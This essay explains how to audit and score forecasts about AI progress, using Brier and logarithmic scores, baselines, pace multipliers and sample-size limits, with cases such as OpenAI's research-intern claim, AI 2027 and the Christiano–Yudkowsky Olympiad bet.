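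For the two robot forecasts, he reasons that a technology nobody can yet demonstrate will not be in use within a year and a half. That is sensible, but it relies on his own knowledge of what laboratories can do, and a sudden advance could prove it wrong. An outside auditor would therefore have more reason to wait until the forecasts come due.

The problem with the forecast about orbital flights is its wording, so waiting would not help. The company Axiom flew paying customers to the International Space Station once a year from 2022 to 2025. Brooks discounts these flights because most of the passengers were official astronauts whose governments had bought the seats. But his forecast said "paying customer", not "tourist", and governments are customers. If one flight a year counts as regular, the forecast failed long before he declared it correct.

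The only early miss came from an unexpected decision. Virgin Galactic had stopped flying in 2024 while it built new vehicles, so only Blue Origin might have reached weekly flights. In January 2026 Blue Origin paused its tourist flights for two years to work on landing people on the Moon. The forecast still counts as a miss, because predicting that something will happen by a deadline partly means predicting that nothing will prevent it by then.

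An auditor can mark early verdicts as provisional and check them again on the original date. This takes almost no effort, and it matters most for NET forecasts, because settling one early ends the test while the forecast can still fail.

In the post, Brooks also dropped the long tables that had filled his annual reviews. He explained that few dated forecasts were left and that many technologies had developed in directions nobody expected in 2018. He had announced the change in January, so it was not a response to a bad result. After the seven early verdicts, 19 forecasts remained open, none dated before 2030, and he promised to return to each when its date came.

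These are reasonable grounds for a shorter annual post, but an auditor should keep a copy of the full tables because Brooks's text can differ from them. He writes that he expected a city to ban human-driven cars from some area by 2032, but the date in his table is 2031.

### OpenAI's research intern

A forecast about work inside an AI company can be harder to check than one about US electric car sales, because the evidence may exist only on that company's computers, whereas car sales figures are public.

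OpenAI (2025) said on an October livestream that it was aiming for an AI research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. This was a goal more than a forecast. Altman said only that the intern was "plausible" by September 2026, and added, "We have set goals and missed them miserably before."

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI declared the first target met "according to our measurements" (*Research acceleration*, 2026). By then, the description of the intern had changed.

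| Date | Speaker | What the intern would be |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist | Able to "meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by using a significant amount of computing power |
| October 2025 | Altman | "sort of an intern-level AI research assistant" |
| March 2026 | Pachocki | A system that can take on tasks that would take a person a few days |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | A system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days |

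In a written version of the target on X, Altman also said the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that run AI models. The September definition does not mention GPUs.

The October wording described an effect, that researchers would work faster. The September test was of an ability, and it covered only well-defined tasks directed by a human. Both limits are fair, because human interns also get well-defined tasks and supervision. Pachocki had given the length of the tasks to MIT Technology Review six months before the deadline, according to Hvylya's *OpenAI sets September deadline for its first autonomous AI research intern*, so that was not added late either.

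But no version included a success rate, so a system that completes one three-day task in 20 and one that completes 19 would both count as able to do such tasks. Nobody settled what "intern-level" meant either. In July 2026 the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose the company's latest model over a human intern for most tasks. He was comparing the model with a person, which the September definition does not require.

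#### What the company published

OpenAI reported that by mid-August its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in its research organisation. This figure measures how long the agents ran. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described it as "three days of research output", but an agent that runs all day and makes no progress adds as much to the total as one that runs all day and solves the problem.

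The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day, which is heavy use but doesn't show that the results were good. Experiments per person had reached a record, though OpenAI noted that its computing power had also grown.

Success rates are more direct evidence about the claim. OpenAI had an AI program judge whether agents had done what researchers asked, and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. The success rate generally rose from January to July. Among successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention.

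A second report, in November, gave agents' success rates on work done without any intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 35% in October for tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13% in March, and 46% for tasks of two to four hours, up from 23%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

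OpenAI could have met its target despite these figures, since its definition allowed for human direction. But the figures show that an intern that needed no help would have been a much harder goal. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that part of the improvement may also have come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over.

The best evidence for the October wording is the second report's survey of 101 people. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff in exchange for three months of access to the best agents. The choice was hypothetical and the respondents worked for the company, but few people would say this about a tool that did not speed up their work. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed still complained about the agents' judgement.

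#### What outsiders could check

Outsiders could confirm the October wording, the deadline and the date of the declaration. They could also test OpenAI's released models on research tasks. A failure would prove little, because OpenAI's researchers have internal tools and large computing budgets. A success would show that the models can do such tasks, but not how often they do them in the company's daily work.

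Outsiders could not examine the tasks that OpenAI counted, check whether the AI program had graded them correctly or see how many cases it left out as uncertain. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) complained that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. The complaint is accurate and gives a reason to doubt the grade, but it is not evidence that the grade is wrong. OpenAI also published figures that weaken its own case, including one on human intervention.

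A fair auditor would record that OpenAI declared the goal met on time, that its published evidence makes this believable for supervised work, and that the goal's original wording was too vague for a firm verdict. The auditor should also note that the declaration is the company's own assessment.

One remedy is to let an outside judge see the private evidence. METR played this role at Anthropic in autumn 2026, when it assessed whether AI was speeding up the company's research. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers therefore still had to trust METR on part of the argument, but METR had not set the goal.

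### When the yardstick disappears

Sometimes a company stops publishing the measure that a forecast depends on. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, lists dangerous abilities that the company tests its models for. One of the original four categories was persuasion, the ability to change what people believe or do. OpenAI rated each model's risk in each category as low, medium, high or critical, and by early 2025 it rated its leading models "medium" for persuasion.

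The forecasting organisation Sage had asked people in its survey about 2025 to forecast how high these ratings would be by the end of the year. In April 2025, eight months before the deadline, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, so there would be no persuasion rating to check the forecasts against. OpenAI said it would deal with the risk in other ways, such as its rules for how models should behave and its limits on political campaigning. Nothing suggests that it had the forecasts in mind.

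Suppose someone had forecast a 20% chance that OpenAI would rate a model "high" for persuasion by 31 December 2025. OpenAI published no such rating, so on a literal reading the event did not happen. But a low forecast would then score well even if models had become highly persuasive. Most people who made this forecast were presumably trying to predict what models would be able to do, and the missing rating doesn't show what they could do.

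The auditor could apply the last rating to December, but only by assuming that eight months of progress had changed nothing. Another organisation's persuasion test might be a good substitute if the auditor chose it before seeing the results, although its threshold would be different and the forecaster never agreed to that test.

If a measure disappears and the criteria include no fallback, the best verdict is usually void. The auditor should keep the forecast in the log with the date the measure disappeared, and treat every forecast on that measure the same way, whichever side it would have favoured. The exception is a forecast explicitly about what OpenAI would publish, because the forecaster also had to estimate the chance that the company would drop the category.

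## Scoring the record

Once judges have given their verdicts, an auditor can combine them into a score. A hit rate requires only the verdicts, so the auditor can calculate one for almost any forecaster. Other scores reveal more, but only if the forecaster stated probabilities, dates or figures that the auditor can compare with what happened.

### The hit rate

Each edition of the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them. By 2026 the report had graded 69 predictions: 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The hit rate is 33/69, or 48%.

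Easy predictions raise a forecaster's hit rate. A forecaster who gets four of ten hard predictions right scores 40%. If she adds ten easy ones, such as "no large country will ban AI next year", and all ten come true, she scores 70% without getting any better at forecasting.

Some of the hits listed in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) were fairly safe. The 2019 edition predicted that no self-driving car company would drive more than 15 million miles that year, and Waymo, the highest of the three companies listed, drove 1.45 million. The 2024 edition predicted that Nvidia's challengers would fail to make a meaningful dent in its position. It also made a much bolder prediction, that a major machine learning conference or workshop would accept a paper generated by AI. A workshop did, but this hit counts the same as the Nvidia one.

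The team says that most of its predictions concern unlikely events, so nobody should compare its hit rate with a coin flip. That is fair for many of them, but the team never recorded how unlikely it thought each event was, so readers cannot adjust the hit rate accordingly.

#### Partial credit

The team calls a prediction partial if it got the direction right but missed a specific condition, such as the size of a deal. If each partial prediction counts as half a hit, the overall score rises from 48% to 57%.

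The choice of how to count partials matters most for the ten predictions from 2025, which produced 2 hits, 5 partials and 3 misses. They score 20% on full hits and 45% with half credit. The 2023 and 2024 sets each produced 5 hits, 2 partials and 3 misses. The report's score on full hits fell from 50% to 20%, its worst result so far. If partials counted in full, it would have scored 70% in all three years.

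Some of the predictions scored as partly correct joined two events. One was that President Trump would issue an executive order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. Trump did issue an order against state AI laws, but the team found no such ruling. An auditor can avoid arguments about half credit by splitting a prediction like this in advance and noting that the second part depends on the first.

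Other grades look wrong under the team's own rules. For example, the team graded its prediction that opposition to data centres would sway some of the 2026 US elections as a partial before the November vote, when an auditor would have left it open.

The team wrongly scored a 2021 prediction as a full hit. The prediction was that a smaller model would match the best score on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test, with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The best score was 90.88%. Google's MaxViT reached 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters, so it missed both thresholds. Readers can find this mistake only because the team publishes the reasons for its scores.

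### Scores for stated probabilities

The Brier score measures the gap between what a forecaster said and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The auditor squares the difference between p and o for each forecast and averages the results, so a lower score is better. If the event doesn't happen, a 90% forecast scores 0.81 and a 60% forecast scores 0.36. If it does happen, they score 0.01 and 0.16.

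Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Someone who picks probabilities at random scores about 0.33, as the forecasting platform Metaculus explains in an older analysis of its own record on AI.

Squaring the gap gives forecasters a reason to be honest. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely, and says so, can expect to score 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Any other number gives a worse expected score, such as 0.25 if she says 90% or 50%. If the auditor averaged the plain gaps instead, she would do best by claiming to be certain, which would lower her expected gap from 0.42 to 0.30. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if it rewards people for stating what they believe.

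If a forecaster gave no probability, the score mostly reflects the auditor's guess at one. For example, an auditor might put Dario Amodei's confidence in his forecast about code anywhere from 63% to 87%. On the reading where the forecast failed, his Brier score would be 0.40 at 63% and 0.76 at 87%, where higher is worse.

#### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. To check it, the auditor groups the forecasts by probability and counts how many in each group came true. If a well-calibrated forecaster gave each of 20 events a 70% chance, about 14 of them should have happened.

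Philip Tetlock's experts failed this test, because events they considered 90% likely happened only about 70% of the time. Those forecasts had a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same score they would have got by saying 50% every time. The experts clearly did know something, because saying 70% would have improved their score to 0.21.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still not be much use. If ten of 20 events happen, a forecaster who gives each a 50% chance is calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. Another gives a 90% chance to ten of the events, of which nine happen, and 10% to the other ten, of which one happens. He is calibrated too, but he scores 0.09 and has told his listeners which events to prepare for. The Brier score rewards both calibration and this ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

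#### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is also a proper rule, and lower is again better. The main difference is that it penalizes forecasters much more heavily for being nearly certain and wrong.

| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not happen | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, event does not happen |
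|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | Infinite |

A wrong forecast made at 100% gets only a slightly larger penalty under the Brier score than one made at 99%, but its penalty under the logarithmic score is infinite. No number of good forecasts can then make up for that one miss.

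The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a 100% forecast that turns out wrong, which makes it awkward for people who say "certainly" in interviews without meaning exactly 100%. But it is better than the Brier score for small risks of disaster. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an accident at 1% and another at 0.01%, and the accident happens. Their Brier scores are 0.98 and 1.00, almost the same, although the first expert's probability was 100 times higher. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2, where lower is better.

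### Baselines

A Brier score means little unless the auditor knows how hard the questions were. A perfectly calibrated forecaster will average 0.21 on events that are 70% likely and less than 0.05 on events that are 95% likely. The auditor therefore needs to compare the forecaster's score with that of a baseline, a simple forecast for the same questions. The forecaster's improvement over the baseline is 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score).

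Metaculus used a forecast of 50% on every question as its baseline. Its users' combined forecasts scored 0.207 on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, 17% better than the baseline. A version that gave more weight to users with good records scored 0.182, 27% better. Metaculus was responding to a claim that its AI forecasts were "near chance", and it was right that 0.207 is better than that. But a 50% baseline is easy to beat. If only a fifth of the events in a set happen, someone who says 20% every time scores 0.16 without knowing anything about the individual questions.

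A baseline also helps with the State of AI Report. If partials count as not having come true, someone who bet against all 69 of its predictions would have been right 36 times, or 52%, slightly better than the report's own 48%. This doesn't show that the team lacks skill. If each event had a 20% chance, guesswork would have produced about 14 hits, and the team got 33. Judging the team's skill depends on how likely the events were, which somebody needed to estimate beforehand.

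For numbers that grow, such as test scores or revenue, the usual baseline extends the past trend. But a straight line and an accelerating curve can both fit the same history. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes how to choose between them by fitting several curves to part of the data and comparing how well each predicts the rest. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of its four measures of AI ability. An auditor who used a straight line for those three would set the baseline too low and make bold forecasters look better than they should. The auditor also needs to fit the curve using only data that existed when the forecaster spoke.

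### Forecasts of a date

Many forecasts about AI give a date for a milestone, and the simplest score is the error in years. A forecaster's median date is the date by which she thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. If her median is mid-2030 and the milestone arrives in mid-2027, her forecast was three years too late.

People often name only a year, so the auditor needs a rule for converting it to a specific date. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project's history of its own forecasts, treats "2030" as the middle of that year.

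The full size of an error isn't known until the milestone arrives. If someone predicted 2024 and it still hasn't happened, the auditor can report only that the error is at least two years and growing. Leaving such cases out of the average would remove the most over-optimistic forecasts and make the forecaster look too cautious. How serious an error is also depends on the forecast's horizon, since a three-year error is large on a four-year forecast and small on a 30-year one.

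#### Scoring a range of dates

Measuring a forecast's error in years leaves out how confident the forecaster was. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project each forecast when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives Kokotajlo's median as November 2027, with an 80% range of January 2027 to April 2030. Lifland's median was January 2030, with an 80% range of June 2027 to October 2070. If the milestone arrives in 2035, Kokotajlo's median will be off by about seven years and Lifland's by about five. But 2035 is outside Kokotajlo's 80% range and inside Lifland's, so the result would be a real surprise only for Kokotajlo.

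To score the whole range, the auditor turns it into a series of yes-or-no forecasts, such as "by the end of 2027" and "by the end of 2028", and averages their Brier scores. Doing this for every possible date gives the continuous ranked probability score. The table shows the calculation for two imaginary forecasters, using only four dates.

| Forecaster | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2029 | By end of 2030 | Score if it arrives in mid-2028 | Score if it arrives in mid-2029 |
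|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects it soon | 50% | 70% | 85% | 90% | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Expects it later | 20% | 35% | 50% | 60% | 0.22 | 0.14 |

The auditor should choose the dates in advance. Adding 2050 and 2060, by which both forecasters are almost sure the milestone will have arrived, would improve both scores and shrink the gap between them.

The choice of scoring rule can matter here too. Metaculus found that its two combined forecasts did about equally well on dates and other quantities under this score. Under the logarithmic score, the one it had made more extreme did worse, because that rule penalizes overconfidence more.

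#### Forecasts that keep changing

Forecasters who take new evidence seriously revise their dates, so an auditor has to say which version of a forecast each score applies to. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the coding milestone was late 2029. He had moved it to mid-2028 by April, a change explained in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), and to November 2027 by August. Scoring only the latest forecast would ignore everyone who acted on the first one.

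Metaculus weights each version of a forecast by how long it stood. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 40% chance for nine months, then 80% for three months, and it happens. Her Brier score is 0.75 × 0.36 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.28. If only her final forecast counted, her score would be 0.04, and she could build an excellent record by revising her forecasts just before each deadline.

### *AI 2027* and the pace multiplier

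Some forecasts describe a series of events instead of a single one. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story in which, during 2027, AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent, or far more capable than people. Its stated goal was predictive accuracy, and it includes figures for test scores, company revenue and computing power.

Grading every sentence as a separate forecast would be unfair, because any story this detailed will get many particulars wrong. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland broadly agreed that he and his co-authors meant the overall date and general path to be reasonable, but that many of the specific details were unlikely.

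The pace multiplier measures how fast reality is moving compared with the story. A multiplier of 1 means that reality is keeping up, and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. If the story reaches some level in six months and reality takes eight, the multiplier is 6/8, or 0.75.

An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found that predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, about a month late. The story had started only in April, so five months of predicted progress took six months, or about 0.83 times the predicted pace. If that pace continued, an event the story placed in January 2027 would arrive about four months late.

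For quantities that grow by doubling, the auditor also has to decide how to measure progress. Suppose a forecast has AI going from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks, but it reaches only four hours. AI has gained three of the seven predicted hours, or 43%, but completed two of the three predicted doublings, or 67%. Doublings are the better measure if the forecast assumes steady percentage growth.

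#### How grouping changes the average

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo published their first grades in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that progress through the end of 2025 had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. They got that figure by grouping the predictions into categories and averaging across them, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the method. Across the 15 individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%.

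The gap arose because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, where growth was mostly on pace. Suppose, for simplicity, that those seven all had a pace of 1 and the other eight, spread over four categories, all had a pace of 0.5. The average pace across predictions would be (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.5)/15 = 0.73, while the average across categories would be (1 + 4 × 0.5)/5 = 0.60.

Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred categories because they think computing power is a weaker indicator of AI progress than direct measures of ability. Their reason is sensible, and their method made their story look less accurate. But an auditor should still choose the grouping before calculating anything, because the choice considerably changes the story's dates. At 65% of the predicted pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 84%, it runs from about May 2027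 to July 2028.

The multiplier also doesn't show whether a rival forecast would have been more accurate. *AI 2027* predicted that by mid-2025 AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, but the best score was 74.5%. Forecasters in a survey were somewhat closer, predicting 88% for the end of the year, when the score was 81%. *AI 2027* was closer on revenue. It predicted $18 billion a year for the leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion, whereas the survey's forecast for the leading companies combined was only about half the actual figure.

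#### The graph with an error

For METR's measure of task length, the grade depends on which version of the forecast the auditor uses. Kokotajlo and his co-authors published a graph of how they expected this length to grow for coding tasks, at an 80% success rate, but the curve didn't match the model it was meant to show. Progress in 2025 ran at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve and 1.04 times the pace of a typical curve from that model.

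The published curve is what readers saw in April 2025, so 0.66 belongs in the track record. The other number is a better guide to whether the model's assumptions were sound.

Critics also found mistakes in the model. According to *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the corrections and other improvements moved one version's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one arriving by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. If none arrives by then, the original figure will have a Brier score of 0.30 and the corrected one 0.09. If one does arrive, the original will do better, scoring 0.20 against 0.49. The record should therefore keep both figures.

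#### A revised starting point

*AI 2027* also forecast how much AI would speed up the software side of AI research. This measure was well behind the forecast in the February grades, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had since decided that their estimate for early 2025 was too high. They had made that estimate before seeing a METR trial in which programmers worked more slowly with early-2025 AI tools. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the year.

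Suppose that in a forecaster's story, AI makes researchers 1.3 times as fast at the start of a year and 1.5 times as fast at the end. The forecaster later decides that the true figures were 1.1 and 1.3. Progress over the year was then zero if measured from the original starting point, but exactly as predicted if measured from the revised one.

In replies to readers, the AI Futures Project called its low grade on this measure "arguably" too harsh. The objection is fair if the forecast is judged only on how quickly AI's contribution grew. But the forecast also got the level wrong, so an auditor should report the growth and the error in the starting level separately.

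#### The grades in August and November 2026

In an August update, Lifland and colleagues estimated that progress was running at roughly 70–90% of the predicted pace, up from 65% in February. Part of the rise may be real, but the two figures cover different predictions. The August figure leaves out the test scores predicted for mid-2025 and the computing power predicted for late 2025. The omitted test scores included the SWE-bench forecast, one of the clearest misses, but computing power had mostly kept pace, so readers cannot tell whether the omissions raised or lowered the total. An auditor could find out by also calculating an August figure for the predictions on the February list.

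Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) found in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that reality was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They started from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which put Anthropic's progress at about twice its historical rate, and calculated that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. The scenario takes 24 months to reach that level, and November 2026 is 19 months after it began, so real progress has been about 1.26 times as fast as the scenario's.

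This covers one measure and one company, so it doesn't replace the August grade for everything else. It is also uncertain, because METR would not have been surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

If the estimate is right, it counts against the group's more recent forecasts. In August 2026, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. That forecast would have a Brier score of at least 0.92 and a logarithmic score of at least 3.2. On this measure, the 2025 story would be closer than the August model.

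A low multiplier for *AI 2027* doesn't prove that its authors believed the wrong date. They say that when they published, they thought 2027 was the most likely year, but that their median dates were somewhat later. So they thought reality would more likely than not fall behind the story. To score those beliefs, an auditor needs the probabilities they gave for each date.

#### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

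Since August 2026 the group has said that its dates assume AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. In November it forecast a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown". In the same post, it urged companies to pause or slow down. If they do, the forecast will no longer apply and can't be checked.

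The condition also needs its own test. A treaty that halts the training of new models would clearly count as a slowdown, but a company's two-month delay of one model for safety checks might not. Unless the group writes down what counts in advance, someone could blame any missed date on some delay.

An auditor must also void hits and misses by the same rule. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to each of ten forecasts that are conditional on no slowdown, and six come true. A slowdown occurred in four cases, two hits and two misses. Voiding all four leaves four hits out of six, or 67%. Voiding only the two misses leaves six out of eight, or 75%. The second method raises the score by removing only misses, but it is tempting because a milestone that arrives despite a slowdown feels like an especially good call.

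In August, the group described the condition as a clarification of its forecasts. An auditor should use the condition to void an earlier forecast only if that forecast's text already contained it.

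## How much a short record can prove

Luck accounts for most of a Brier score based on five forecasts, even if an auditor calculates it to three decimal places. Suppose two people forecast the same events, each of which has a 70% chance of happening. One knows this and always says 70%, while the other knows nothing about the events and always says 50%. The informed forecaster needs dozens of questions to score reliably better.

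### Counting the questions

The informed forecaster's expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21. Her rival always scores 0.25, so she can expect to lead by 0.04.

Her lead varies much more on a single question. If the event happens, she scores 0.09 and beats her rival by 0.16. If it doesn't, she scores 0.49 and loses by 0.24. The standard deviation of her lead, a measure of how far it typically differs from its average, is 0.4 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.18. That is more than four times the lead she is trying to show.

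Averaging over N independent questions cuts this variation to 0.18/√N, which statisticians call the standard error. By convention, a lead counts as convincing if it is at least two standard errors, because luck alone seldom produces one that large. Her expected lead reaches that size when

N = (2 × 0.183 / 0.04)² ≈ 84

After ten questions, she has a 65% chance of being ahead of someone who knows nothing, a 20% chance of being tied and a 15% chance of being behind. After 84 questions, her expected lead is two standard errors, but she has only about a 50% chance of a lead that large, because her actual lead is as likely to fall below the expected one as above it. She needs about 165 questions to raise that chance to 80%.

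These two forecasters are also unusually far apart. Halving the distance between two forecasters quadruples the number of questions needed to tell them apart. If the rival said 60% instead of 50%, it would take 336 questions instead of 84, and if he said 65%, it would take 1,344.

Forecasters of US presidential elections face the same problem. *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) calculates how long a good forecaster would need to build a better record than a pundit who flips a coin. A forecaster who picks the winner 75% of the time needs 24 elections, or 96 years, for a 95% chance of having the better record. One who picks the winner 55% of the time needs 559 elections. Both figures assume that the forecaster's skill never changes, so they are optimistic.

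Contests with many entrants are even harder to interpret. *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020) studied 57 people who gave probabilities for all 64 matches. Even with exactly correct probabilities, the winner would have needed about 576 matches for a 95% chance of finishing first. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, found in simulations that the winner of a large tournament is less likely than intuition suggests to be one of the best few forecasters. Decent forecasters outnumber the best ones, and any of them may get lucky.

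#### The records that executives have

*2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly series, graded 12 forecasts about 2025, each from a different person. Elon Musk and Dario Amodei were the only heads of large AI companies among the forecasters. Only one forecast included a probability, a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year.

The compiler chose forecasts for convenience, so Musk and Amodei have certainly made others. But an executive who made five gradable, independent forecasts every year would need 17 years to reach 84. Even the State of AI Report has graded only 69 predictions.

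The most important predictions concern the arrival of artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do nearly everything people can. Sarma and colleagues point out that experts necessarily lack a track record on this question.

### Forecasts that come true together

The 84 questions also have to be independent, and forecasts about AI usually aren't. Suppose an optimist makes 20 forecasts in January 2026 about the end of 2027, covering test scores, the length of tasks that AI can finish and sales of AI coding tools. All 20 express the same judgement about the pace of progress, so most will probably come true together if AI progresses faster than most people expect, or fail together if progress stalls.

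A standard formula converts such a set into an equivalent number of independent forecasts:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of forecasts and r is the correlation between the results of any two of them. The correlation is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if both forecasts always come true or fail together. For 20 forecasts with a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 20/6.7, or about three.

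| Correlation | 20 forecasts are worth | 100 forecasts are worth | Most that any number can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

The last column is 1/r. At a correlation of 0.3, an auditor who tracked down another 80 forecasts from the same month would learn almost nothing more. A set of forecasts of any size can be as informative as 84 independent ones only if the correlation is below about 0.012.

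Grimmer and colleagues make the same point about elections. An error in the polls tends to affect many states at once, so calling all 50 correctly on one night is weaker evidence of skill than 50 independent successes would be. Only forecasts of more elections can solve this problem, because forecasts for more states or counties on the same night would share the error. For AI, the equivalent is forecasts made in different years about different periods, though even these may share an error if the forecaster holds the same mistaken view throughout.

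There is good evidence that many measures of AI ability are correlated. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single factor accounts for 79.4% of the variation in leading models' test scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that one overall capability number for each model predicts its scores on individual tests well. The exceptions include what one analyst called "Claudiness", a tendency for Anthropic's Claude models to be strong at coding but weaker at vision and mathematics.

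Both results compare different models, so neither provides a value for r. Two forecasts about test scores are probably highly correlated, while a forecast about a test score and one about a court ruling may be almost independent. The 0.3 is an assumption, so an auditor should repeat the calculation with lower and higher values. It also helps to sort the forecasts by what they mainly depend on, such as model ability, company revenue or government action, and to report the number of groups.

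When a person's forecasts are correlated, a run of misses is weaker evidence of poor judgment, just as a run of successes is weaker evidence of skill. A sceptic who got 15 forecasts wrong because AI improved faster than expected may have made only one large mistake.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on the Mathematical Olympiad

A question on which two well-known people gave different probabilities in advance is especially valuable when there are so few forecasts to go on. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected more gradual progress, found one such question in November 2021, when they disagreed about how soon AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students.

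Christiano set out the terms a few months later in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The question was whether an AI built before the 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 contest would win gold in it under the contest's time limits. Christiano gave this an 8% chance. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", which Christiano treated as exactly 16% after emailing him. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years, but Yudkowsky gave no figure for that.

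#### Deciding who was right

In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems reached the silver standard, but people had to translate the problems for them, and some solutions took up to three days. Christiano had said beforehand that a silver would not count.

In July 2025 OpenAI announced a gold-level result on the International Math Olympiad. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying that the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet. Willison writes in a later post that Google DeepMind also reached gold within the time limit that month.

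Traders on the prediction site Manifold still argued about the terms. In the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, they disputed whether a new model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems in 2025. Christiano ruled that it could not, because the AI had to exist before the contest. The IMO Grand Challenge, the competition that inspired the disagreement, also required the AI to be open source. Neither winning system was, but Yudkowsky had excluded that condition when he gave his figure. The market resolved to "yes" in December 2025, with Christiano's agreement.

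#### What the result was worth

The likelihood ratio compares the probabilities that two forecasters gave to what happened. Here it is Yudkowsky's 0.16 divided by Christiano's 0.08, or 2. A listener who had thought the two men equally likely to have the better view of such questions should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, while one who had favoured Christiano by 4 to 1 should still favour him by 2 to 1.

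Christiano called this one "bit" of credit, since each bit doubles the odds. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84 in his favour, or about an eighth of a bit. He stood to gain less because both men had said an AI probably would not win gold.

Yudkowsky gave AI a 16% chance of winning gold, so his Brier score on this question is 0.71, against 0.85 for Christiano. Someone who had said 50% would have scored 0.25, a better score than either. One reader of Christiano's post put the chance at 30%, and another thought most people working in deep learning would go above 16%.

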